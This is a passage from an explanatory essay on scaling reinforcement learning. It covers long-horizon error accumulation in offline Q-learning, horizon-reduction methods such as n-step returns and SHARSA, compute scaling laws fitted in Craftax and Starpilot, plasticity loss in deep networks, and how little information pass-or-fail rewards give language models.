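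*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies processes in which each stage blurs the effects of earlier stages. The information in the final result about an earlier stage then shrinks by a constant factor η per stage. In Emadi's example, a factory makes chips in 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. With η = 0.85, the final test can reveal the quality of work up to about 47 stages back, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. With η = 0.90, the reach is 72 stages and the final test is enough. More data helps little because the reach grows with the logarithm of the number of wafers. Testing 20,000 would extend it by only about 4 stages in the first case. The result depends on the blurring. Emadi notes that under the usual assumption of good coverage, learning from a single score increases the data needed, but not exponentially. That matches Ren and Xie's result for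 summed rewards.

A single right-or-wrong score gives very little information per token of a long answer. DeepSeek nevertheless trained R1-Zero mainly on whether its final answers were correct. The starting model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so correct answers were common enough to learn from, whereas a model that wrote at random would almost never have earned a reward.

### Simulators, live trials and past records

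The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that many agents can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. For example, a thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project. It is easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents testing its checkout. Patel offers this as one reason why computer use had improved more slowly than coding. He also mentions a shortage of good training data with images and video.

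Engineers can build copies of websites, and Patel expects AI systems to make that cheaper. He sees no similar solution for starting a business or winning a court case. These can take months or years, and nobody can repeat them with one decision changed. AI companies are betting that skills learned on repeatable tasks will carry over to such work, but Patel considers that an open question.

Lyft's system suggests that easy access to many similar trips matters more for training than being able to rerun the same one. The system learned from trips as they happened, and although none could be rerun, there were enormous numbers of short trips.

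A simulator provides both repetition and replay, but a policy that works in it may fail outside. The gap between simulated and real performance can be larger than the simulator's average error suggests, because training favours policies whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose an engineer trains 100 policies that would perform equally well in reality, and each simulated score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The policy with the highest score will look about 5 points better than it is. DiDi's simulator predicted more than twice the gain that the company later measured in one city, though a result from a single city can't establish whether this selection effect was the cause.

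Engineers often vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions, but it then performs somewhat worse in each condition than a policy trained for that condition alone. Suppose the cooling store loses 20% on half the simulated days and 50% on the rest, and the controller can't tell which kind of day it is. The cheapest policy on average is to buy 12.5 units every morning. If the real store always loses 50%, that policy costs 23.75 a day, while a policy trained for that loss would buy 20 units and cost 20.

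Live trials avoid the gap but are slow and sometimes dangerous. Seohong Park, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in his essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) that a robot would need more than several months to gather as many samples as developers use to train a language model by reinforcement learning. A person would have to be there day and night to reset it. Off-policy methods usually need far fewer trials, and Park notes that one taught a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes.

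Learning only from past records requires no new data and puts nobody at risk, but the agent can't test its guesses. A neural network estimates the value of an action missing from the records by generalising from other actions, and the estimate can be badly wrong. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are missing from the records, each is really worth 5 less than the best recorded action, and the network's estimates for them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.7 above the value of the best recorded action.

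In live training, the agent would try the overrated action, see the poor result and lower its estimate. Offline, it can't test the action, so the error stays and spreads to earlier states through the training targets. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) lists this reliance on unsupported actions among the basic constraints on offline learning.

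Offline methods reduce the problem by lowering the estimated values of rarely recorded actions, by keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour, or by choosing only among actions that appear in the records. The resulting policy can combine good decisions from different days, but the records provide no evidence about decisions that nobody made. These gaps in the records also make it hard to estimate how well a new policy will perform before running it.

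### How small errors build up

Offline learning that relies on bootstrapping has another weakness, which can remain even when the records cover every useful action. If every update, or backup, adds a constant error of 0.01, the total error in a value can reach

0.01 + γ(0.01) + γ²(0.01) + … = 0.01/(1 − γ)

which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible value at γ = 0.999 is 1,000, so an error of 10 may look harmless. But the agent chooses by comparing actions, and a single action out of a thousand often changes the return by much less than 10. An error shared equally by all actions would leave their order unchanged, but errors usually differ between actions and states.

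*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end of the run. Over 1,000 steps, errors of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.3 if they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, because they partly cancel. Q-learning makes errors more likely to share a sign because it takes a maximum over estimated values, which selects overestimates.

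In both cases, the training software still reports a one-step error of 0.01, so a small training error is weak evidence that the values are accurate.

An obvious remedy is to use n recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, which is called an n-step return. If each backup still adds an error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.01/(1 − γⁿ). For γ = 0.999, this bound is about 0.16 with n = 64, compared with 10 with n = 1.

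### Experiments with a billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data could overcome the problem of long horizons without such remedies. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks from the benchmark OGBench. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into position. In two others, the arm has to solve Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours, on grids of 4×5 and 4×6 buttons. In the last, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The agents had to learn from a sparse signal that showed only whether they had reached the goal.

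Scripted controllers produced the records by moving cubes, pressing buttons and walking around at random. The largest dataset for each task contained a billion transitions (records of a single step), 1,000 times the usual number. Park and colleagues also removed other difficulties by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropping test goals that might require knowledge beyond the records. To check that the records covered enough useful behaviour, they confirmed that data from the same scripts was good enough to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

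The four standard methods compared were IQL and SAC+BC, which bootstrap their value estimates; CRL, which learns values without bootstrapping; and flow BC, which only imitates the records. None solved all four tasks with a billion transitions, and all four methods failed completely with eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped improving far below 100%.

Larger networks didn't solve the problem either. Park and colleagues enlarged the SAC+BC networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, a size that took eight days to train. Performance improved on some tasks, then levelled off or fell. They also tried transformers and other network designs, other kinds of policy, groups of value networks, longer training, and different regularisation strengths, learning rates and batch sizes. None of these changes helped consistently. They acknowledge that some untested setting might work, but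 their results show that a team could use a great deal of computing power without finding one.

To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock" with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version that used 64-step returns. The two had similar one-step training errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its value estimates, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its errors were largest in the states furthest from the end, as expected from the accumulation argument. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower updates to the target values gave little or no improvement.

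Shortening the horizon did help on the robot tasks. Park and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. One is to use n-step returns, which reduce the number of backups. The other is to split the policy into two levels, where the upper level chooses an intermediate goal and the lower level selects actions to reach it. Their method, SHARSA, does both. Its upper level proposes several intermediate goals, a learned value function picks the best, and the lower level imitates the recorded behavior to reach it.

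*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports success rates for these methods on the same four tasks and on a task with four cubes and 100 million transitions.

| Method | Shorter horizon | Humanoid maze | 4×5 puzzle | 4×6 puzzle | Four cubes | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| IQL | No | 3% | 20% | 17% | 41% | 0% |
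| SAC+BC | No | 5% | 19% | 11% | 39% | 0% |
| CRL | No bootstrapping | 62% | 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| One-step temporal difference | No | 3% | 19% | 13% | 20% | 0% |
| n-step temporal difference | Values | 78% | 92% | 53% | 21% | 0% |
| HIQL | Policy | 25% | 12% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| SHARSA | Both | 42% | 90% | 55% | 74% | 15% |

The clearest comparison is between the rows for one-step and n-step temporal differences. Using several real rewards instead of one raised success from 3% to 78% in the maze and from 19% to 92% on the smaller puzzle. This made almost no difference with cubes, where splitting the policy helped more. HIQL, which splits the policy but keeps one-step value learning, did better than IQL with four cubes but worse on both puzzles.

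These results support the claim that accumulated error limits some tasks, but don't show that it explains every failure. CRL avoids bootstrapping and still fails on the puzzles. Jeon and Lee point out that the cube tasks have shorter horizons than the maze, but their new method does much better in the maze. Park and colleagues themselves argue that a long horizon makes the policy harder to learn even when the values are perfect, because the right action depends on a distant goal in a more complicated way.

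Even with their remedies, no method mastered all four tasks, and SHARSA sometimes did worse with more data. In his essay, Park writes that most existing remedies reduce the accumulation only by a constant factor, and he believes that current Q-learning does not scale readily to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. As anecdotal support, he notes that AlphaZero and the training of reasoning models did not use temporal-difference learning. But those projects could easily generate fresh rollouts, so a method that reuses old data was less necessary.

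### What a shorter horizon can hide

Nidadala and Guthi argue that shortening the horizon can discard information that more data cannot restore. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 point at each step but triggers a large penalty after the last step. With 11 steps and a penalty of 100, always choosing the greedy action gives −89, while never choosing it gives 0. A learner that counts only the rewards before the penalty will learn to choose the greedy action, however many runs it trains on.

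In another example, the first action determines the final reward, but the records consist of short segments that begin after that action and end before the reward. The segments look identical whichever first action was taken, so a learner can't determine from them which action was better. In a third example, the result is the same because the network represents two different situations as one.

The arguments are correct for learners restricted in these ways, and follow almost directly from the restrictions. They don't automatically apply to the n-step returns that Park and colleagues used, because these returns add an estimated value for everything after the last real reward. In the greedy example, the estimate can carry the penalty back to earlier steps if the state shows whether the agent has already chosen the greedy action.

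The choice of sensors therefore matters for the building. Suppose an engineer cuts the records into one-hour segments, but the morning purchase and the afternoon bill are six hours apart. If the state includes the contents of the cooling store, the value at the end of each segment can reflect the coming saving. If nobody measured the store, the morning segments show only a cost, and the afternoon segments show low bills with no visible cause.

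The more immediate danger of n-step returns is that they include the consequences of any bad decisions that were recorded. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on a combination lock by replacing some of the correct actions in 64-step segments with wrong ones. Replacing 1.1% of the later actions leaves half of the segments free of mistakes. With clean data, the one-step method's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock lengthened from 512 to 4,096 states, but the 64-step method's error did not. When any actions were replaced, the 64-step method's errors became very large. The best number of steps therefore depends on the quality of the records as well as the length of the task.

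Results on robot tasks show the same risk. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that on a task with three cubes, n-step returns reduced success from 11.1% to 0.7% for one type of policy. The paper's own method, which kept one-step targets but penalised value estimates that contradicted the recorded returns, reached 36.2%. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that an offline n-step target combines rewards earned by the policy that collected the data with an estimate for the new policy, so it is unclear which policy's value the agent is learning. Generating the intermediate steps with a learned model of the environment avoids this, but the targets then depend on that model's accuracy.

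### Newer ways to learn from old records

Xu and colleagues address the problem by deciding at each step whether to keep following the record. A model of the recorded behaviour generates several alternative actions, and the value function scores them. If the recorded action scores at least as high as the best alternative, the target includes its consequences. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses an estimate for the rest. On the corrupted lock, this method gave smaller errors than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge one weakness, which is that the decision relies on the same value function that the method is meant to correct.

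On six groups of robot tasks, the method averaged a 74% success rate, compared with 49% for 8-step returns. Of its targets, 77% used only one real reward, and none used more than six. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing which targets to extend, and long returns weren't necessary.

Treating several actions as one decision also shortens the horizon. It avoids the bias from later actions in the records because the value function scores the whole sequence. But the number of options multiplies, as it does with joint actions: eight consecutive choices among 5 cooling settings give 5⁸, or about 390,000, possible sequences. The controller also can't react until the sequence ends. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an existing method that used eight-action sequences reached 100% on two of the simpler task groups and 0% on both humanoid mazes. Adding their selective targets raised its average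 from 45% to 81%.

In *RL without TD learning*, Park (2025) proposed replacing temporal-difference learning with a divide-and-conquer approach, which *Transitive RL* (2025) develops for tasks where an agent has to reach a goal. The agent can learn the value of a long route by multiplying the values of its parts. If reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, a goal d steps away has a value of γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a route of 6 steps followed by one of 4 has a value of 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35, the same as a single route of 10 steps.

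Transitive RL splits the recorded routes at random points and learns the parts in no particular order. Jeon and Lee instead split each route in half repeatedly and learn the shortest pieces first. A route of 1,024 steps then needs 10 rounds of joining, whereas one-step learning has to pass the value back through more than 1,000 estimates. When Jeon and Lee trained on the longest pieces first, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. Since the recorded routes may be far from the shortest, they also add a separate n-step rule to find shortcuts that combine parts of different runs.

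Their method averaged 64% on the five tasks in the table, compared with 55% for SHARSA and 45% for Transitive RL. It solved the smaller puzzle every time and the larger one in 87% of attempts, but it succeeded only 5% of the time with eight cubes, where SHARSA did best at 15%. The multiplication rule assumes that each action always has the same effect. When outcomes are random, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a building affected by the weather.

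The 74% average that Xu and colleagues report comes after their agents trained for a million steps on records and then for another million with live trials. After the first stage, the average was 40%. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, success rose from 1% after training on the records to 87% after the live trials. These tests used different datasets from Park and colleagues' experiments, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that even a limited period of live trials can improve results more than a better way of learning from the records. A team that can't run live trials should judge the method by its scores after the first stage.

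## Predicting what more computing power buys in games and control

A team that has found a source of experience still has to decide how much computing power to use for training. Developers of language models often make this decision with scaling laws fitted to small training runs. When a model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset, its error falls smoothly as computing power grows, so developers can use the small runs to forecast the error of a large one.

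Forecasting is harder in reinforcement learning because the data change as the policy changes. An agent that gets better at a game reaches situations that weaker agents rarely met, so small training runs contain little information about them.

Average return is also an uneven measure of skill. Starpilot is a simple shooting game in which the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. As Hilton, Tang and Schulman explain in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but only a little more ability to average 15 or 20. The average can therefore jump while skill improves steadily. It can also stall, for example while an agent learns to survive longer but doesn't yet reach the end.

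### Early scaling laws

In a two-player game, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring who wins. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating. A player rated d points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents with the AlphaZero method to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. As play improved from random to perfect, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. An agent with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of the games. Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones.

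Hilton and colleagues studied single-agent games. Instead of return, they measured each policy's "intrinsic performance", the least computing power that any model in the same family needs to reach that policy's return. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, every policy that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵. Intrinsic performance rose smoothly with model size and experience, so they could estimate how to divide a given amount of computing power between the two. But they couldn't use it to forecast the return from more computing power, because the computing power needed for a return is known only after a model has reached it.

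### Google DeepMind's three forecasts

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed that gap in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026). They fitted laws for the best training settings, the best model size and the resulting performance, and tested all three on larger runs. They trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, on Starpilot and Craftax, a survival game in which the agent explores, fights and descends through a series of levels.

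They began with the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of observations behind each update. At each of seven compute budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations, they tried all 196 combinations of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four model sizes. Luck has a large effect on such runs, so they repeated them with different random seeds. They then resampled the results 1,000 times, recorded the best settings each time, and fitted the law to all of those settings.

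Scaling laws fitted to compute budgets of up to 10¹⁶ operations predicted good settings for a budget of 10¹⁷. In Starpilot, the predicted settings earned an average return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings in the search. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8. Under the final Craftax law, the batch size grows by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in budget. The learning rate hardly changes. The paper's text describes a slight rise in Craftax, but its table of final fits shows a slight fall, perhaps because those fits include two larger budgets.

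Zheng and colleagues next chose the model size. If a model uses M operations for each frame of the game and trains on D frames, the compute budget is C = M × D, so at a fixed budget a larger model trains on fewer frames. They trained several sizes at each budget, with ten runs per size, and fitted a parabola to find the best one. In Craftax, the best size grew in proportion to C^0.43. With ten times the budget, the best model should therefore be about 2.7 times as large and train on about 3.7 times as many frames.

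They fitted this law up to 10¹⁷ operations and tested it at 10¹⁸. The predicted model size was 3% too large in Craftax and 31% too large in Starpilot. The oversized Starpilot model still scored only 8 Elo points below the best one.

Those Elo points come from simulated matches. Zheng and colleagues reserved 1,024 game instances and had every trained agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance wins it, and a tie counts as half a win for each. If one agent does better on 600 instances, worse on 300 and ties on 124, its win rate is 64.6%, which corresponds to a lead of about 105 points. They fitted the final ratings to the results from all the pairs together, with a random policy's rating set to zero.

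An Elo rating depends only on which of the two returns is higher in each match, so an uneven reward scale distorts it less than it distorts average return. At 10¹⁸ operations in Craftax, a law fitted to average return had a large error, while the Elo law was off by 45 points, equivalent to an error of about 6 percentage points in a win rate.

### The Craftax forecast at a larger budget

The fitted law for Craftax is

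Elo = 223.86 log₁₀(C) − 1987

At C = 10¹⁹ this gives 223.86 × 19 − 1987, or about 2,267. Zheng and colleagues trained an agent ten times with that budget and the predicted settings, and it reached 2,186.

A shortfall of 81 points means that an agent with the predicted rating would win about 61% of matches against the real one. The shortfall looks larger in terms of computing power, because the agent performed only as well as the law predicts for less than half the computing power it had. At 224 points per tenfold increase, 81 points correspond to a factor of 2.3.

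The gain from the last tenfold increase in computing power was also smaller than the law predicts. In Craftax, with the predicted model size, the rating rose from 2,063 at 10¹⁸ operations to 2,186 at 10¹⁹, a gain of 123 points instead of 224. In Starpilot, the gain was 210 points instead of 241. Results from one larger budget can't establish whether the Craftax curve is bending or the settings were slightly wrong, but the shortfall is a good reason not to extend the line by another factor of ten.

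Performance also rises only modestly with computing power. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares training with independent sampling, which means making many attempts and keeping the best. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Training gained little more than half that in Craftax, although the comparison is loose because a trained agent doesn't get to choose the best of many attempts.

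The Craftax agent still set a record, scoring 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. The paper doesn't define the percentage. The new agent trained on 135 billion frames, about 34 times as many as the earlier agent's 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed to make the best use of computing power, not of data. The record therefore shows what a large, well-divided computing budget can achieve, but not that their algorithm learns more from each frame.

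That matters wherever experience is slow to collect. The building controller, which takes one step every five minutes, would need about 1.3 million years to collect 135 billion steps, while a simulator running 10,000 steps a second would need about five months.

The forecasts also took a lot of computing power. Running the 196 combinations with five seeds each, at 10¹⁷ operations per run, takes about 10²⁰ operations, ten times as many as one run at 10¹⁹. Some of this computation was for checking the laws rather than fitting them, and a team could use less by searching fewer settings. A full search makes most sense for a team that plans many large runs, or one run far larger than its tests.

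An operator also needs to know the size of each win or loss, which an Elo rating doesn't measure. Suppose a new building controller costs $1 less to run than the old one on nine days out of ten and $100 more on the tenth. Its Elo rating would be about 382 points higher, although it costs $91 more over the ten days. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is relative to the agents in the comparison and may be less informative when the size of a reward matters. Jones adds that Elo assumes consistent rankings. It fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another.

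### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

The smooth Craftax law does not show how irregular the results are at small computing budgets. Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes and found that the larger one did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. A team that tested only near the middle of this range would have concluded that larger models do not improve performance.

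Their explanation starts with the game's rules. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level, the door to the dungeon below is already open, but it is inside a mountain and hard to reach. Agents learn to fight first because fighting is easier. They later learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stop fighting on the way. The network can then reuse the capacity it had used for fighting, so extra capacity helps little at that point. The smaller model has the advantage because it trains on more frames with the same amount of computing power.

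The agents' recorded achievements fit this account. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they entered it more often and avoided battles.

Zheng and colleagues connect the pattern to "ray interference", which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described in *Ray Interference*. It requires that learning one skill disturbs another, as often happens when both depend on the same network, and that the agent learns on-policy, so that it gets little practice at whatever it does badly.

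Schaul and colleagues worked this out for an agent that faces two situations, each with a different correct action. Let J₁ and J₂ be its chances of choosing correctly in each. One shared parameter pushes the agent toward the same action in both situations, so the skills compete. Under policy-gradient training, J₁ changes at the rate

2 J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. Suppose J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5. The stronger skill then improves at a rate of about 0.10, while the weaker one gets worse at a rate of about 0.006. When the stronger skill is almost perfect, the second term disappears and the weaker one can recover. But if J₁ has fallen to 0.01 by then, it improves at a rate of only 0.0002, so overall performance stays flat for a long time.

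Labelled examples remove the plateau because the correct action appears in the data even when the agent would rarely choose it. At J₁ = 0.01, the gradient for that skill is 100 times as strong with labels as with trial and error. Schaul and colleagues also removed the plateau by using a separate network for each situation, or by collecting data with a random policy.

Zheng and colleagues tried neither remedy in Craftax, so their explanation remains a plausible conjecture. It leads them to doubt that a single law can cover every environment, because the interference depends on a game's rules and rewards and on the learning algorithm. Another algorithm might scale differently in the same game. Language-model studies such as ScaleRL fit their own curves for similar reasons. The worst case for a forecaster is a change of skill that happens only above the largest budget tested, because smaller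 runs would not reveal it.

### Why larger networks often did worse

A scaling law is useful only if larger networks can use a larger computing budget, and in reinforcement learning they often couldn't. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged SimBa, a network design intended to scale well, on four difficult simulated control tasks. Performance fell once the networks passed about 17 million parameters. On one task, a network with 109 million parameters also represented situations in fewer distinct ways than one with 4.5 million.

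One cause is plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn as training goes on. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. Plasticity loss does more damage in reinforcement learning than in training on fixed data, because the agent's situations and value targets keep changing and the network has to keep adapting.

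Inactive units are a common sign of plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that their share rose steadily as agents learned Atari games by deep Q-learning. A standard unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so training can't easily reactivate it. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as still unclear whether inactive units cause the decline or only accompany it.

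Depth makes learning harder because the gradient passes back through every layer. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.8, about 41% of it reaches the first layer of a 4-layer network, but less than a millionth reaches the first layer of a 64-layer network. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used an image-labelling task to study this effect separately from the rest of reinforcement learning. Shallow and deep networks both learned fixed labels well. When the researchers periodically shuffled the labels, shallow networks partly recovered, but deep networks collapsed and their gradients shrank. Changing targets can therefore make a deep network fail to learn, even without rewards or exploration.

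Several remedies work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues added connections that carry the input features directly to every later layer, and used an optimiser that takes the curvature of the error into account. Together, these improved a Q-learning agent on 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83%. Ma and colleagues deleted a random share of the connections before training. On some tasks, large networks thinned this way scored up to 40% higher than full ones of the same size, though heavy thinning hurt small networks.

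Plasticity loss doesn't explain every failure. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three control tasks and found that methods for preserving plasticity helped on the two harder ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, the main problem was unstable temporal-difference learning, and keeping the network adaptable doesn't help much if its targets are unreliable.

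### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Most reinforcement learning networks have had only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained far deeper ones by changing both the learning objective and the network. They used contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which also appears in Park and colleagues' experiments, to teach an agent to reach goals without bootstrapping.

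The critic receives a state and action from a recorded run, together with several possible goals. One goal is a state that the agent really reached later in that run, and the others come from different runs. The critic gives each goal a score f, and training reduces the loss

−log [ exp(f of the true goal) / sum of exp(f) over all the goals ]

With four goals, a score of 2 for the true one and 0 for the others gives the true goal a probability of 71% and a loss of 0.34. If all four scores were equal, the probability would be 25% and the loss 1.39. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for its goal. Each recorded run supplies its own correct answers, so the agent needs no reward function or human demonstrations.

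To keep deep networks trainable, Wang and colleagues normalised the signals in each layer and added a shortcut around every block of four layers. They tested the networks in simulation on robot arms, a four-legged robot called Ant and a humanoid. The table gives the training time and the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Hours, 4 layers | Hours, 64 layers |
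|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Arm, hard bin picking | 38 | 219 | 18.4 | 29.6 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 5.1 | 24.0 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 8.7 | 46.7 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 12.5 | 50.3 |

The largest relative gain that Wang and colleagues report, 1,051-fold in the humanoid's big maze, is the least impressive in practice, because the 4-layer agent scored almost zero and the 64-layer agent still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. The result for the humanoid without a maze is stronger evidence, since its time near the goal rose from about 1% to 65%.

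Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising gradually. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the goal, while with 16 layers it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a maze wall. Such jumps make forecasting harder, because a team that stopped at 8 layers might see no sign of the improvement at 16.

Wang and colleagues tried 1,024 layers only in the humanoid mazes and reported that performance kept improving in the U-shaped one. Training the policy became unstable at that depth, so they kept the policy network at 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic. Training took 134 hours, compared with 17 hours for 64 layers in the same series of runs.

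Deeper networks did better partly because they collected better data. In one experiment, a deep and a shallow network both learned from experience that a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because its experience covered too little of the task.

The result didn't extend to SAC or TD3, two standard methods that bootstrap, which didn't improve with depth beyond four layers. Extra depth also gave little benefit to contrastive learning from fixed records. In two of three such offline tasks, performance fell sharply as the networks grew from 4 to 64 layers. Much larger networks also failed in Park and colleagues' experiments on long horizons.

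The 64-layer contrastive agent beat every other method tested on eight of ten tasks, but it didn't surpass SAC in the two larger humanoid mazes, which were among the hardest tasks. SAC took about 3 and 9 hours to train on those mazes, compared with 47 and 50 for the contrastive agent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive algorithm is critical. Their comparison doesn't show which part of the algorithm matters, because the algorithm both replaces bootstrapping and turns learning into a classification problem. Bootstrapping doesn't always prevent larger networks from working, since Creus Castanyer and colleagues got deep networks to work on Atari with Q-learning, which uses bootstrapping.

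Later work suggests that some of the gains can be achieved with less computing power. *ANCRe* (2026) reports that standard networks with shortcuts tend to underuse added depth, and that rearranging the connections helps. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained the contrastive critic on sequences of three actions instead of single ones. In Ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer network trained this way performed about as well as an ordinary 16-layer one. This is a reason to try a better learning objective on a small network before training a deep one.

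## Predicting what more computing power buys in language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with a large advantage over the agents in Craftax because it has already been through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text. Developers have to divide computing power among pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running the model each time someone uses it).

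### Training on tasks with checkable answers

The usual method is the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. It needs tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's weight in the update is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. That average serves as the baseline, so the method needs no learned value function and no bootstrapping.

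The size of the weights depends on how hard the question is. If 10% of the answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +3 and each wrong one −0.33. If 90% are correct, the weights are +0.33 and −3. A rare correct answer therefore has a large effect, but most groups don't contain one when the question is very hard. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do.

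Every token in an answer gets the same weight, whether it was a decisive step or a filler word. A long answer therefore provides little feedback on many choices.

### How much a pass-or-fail result can teach

In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave two arguments that this kind of training would soon become too expensive to scale much further. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates how much information a model can gain from each token it generates.

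Information is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning the result of an attempt provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%, because a predictable result is less informative. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for early reasoning models, therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits a token.

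Pre-training supplies a correct answer for every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. This gives it the capacity to store about 3 bits per token. By these figures, pre-training offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning with 10,000-token attempts. If an agent writes a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, the ratio is at least 3 million.

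These are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that real models may fall well short of them in either kind of training. Scores for partial success can also carry more than one bit, and much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning. He accepts that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. He guesses that its low information content makes the improvement less broad, so that models improve greatly on the tasks developers choose but gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

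### Why the next tenfold increase costs more

Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses measured results from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used. Using 100 times more computing power for inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

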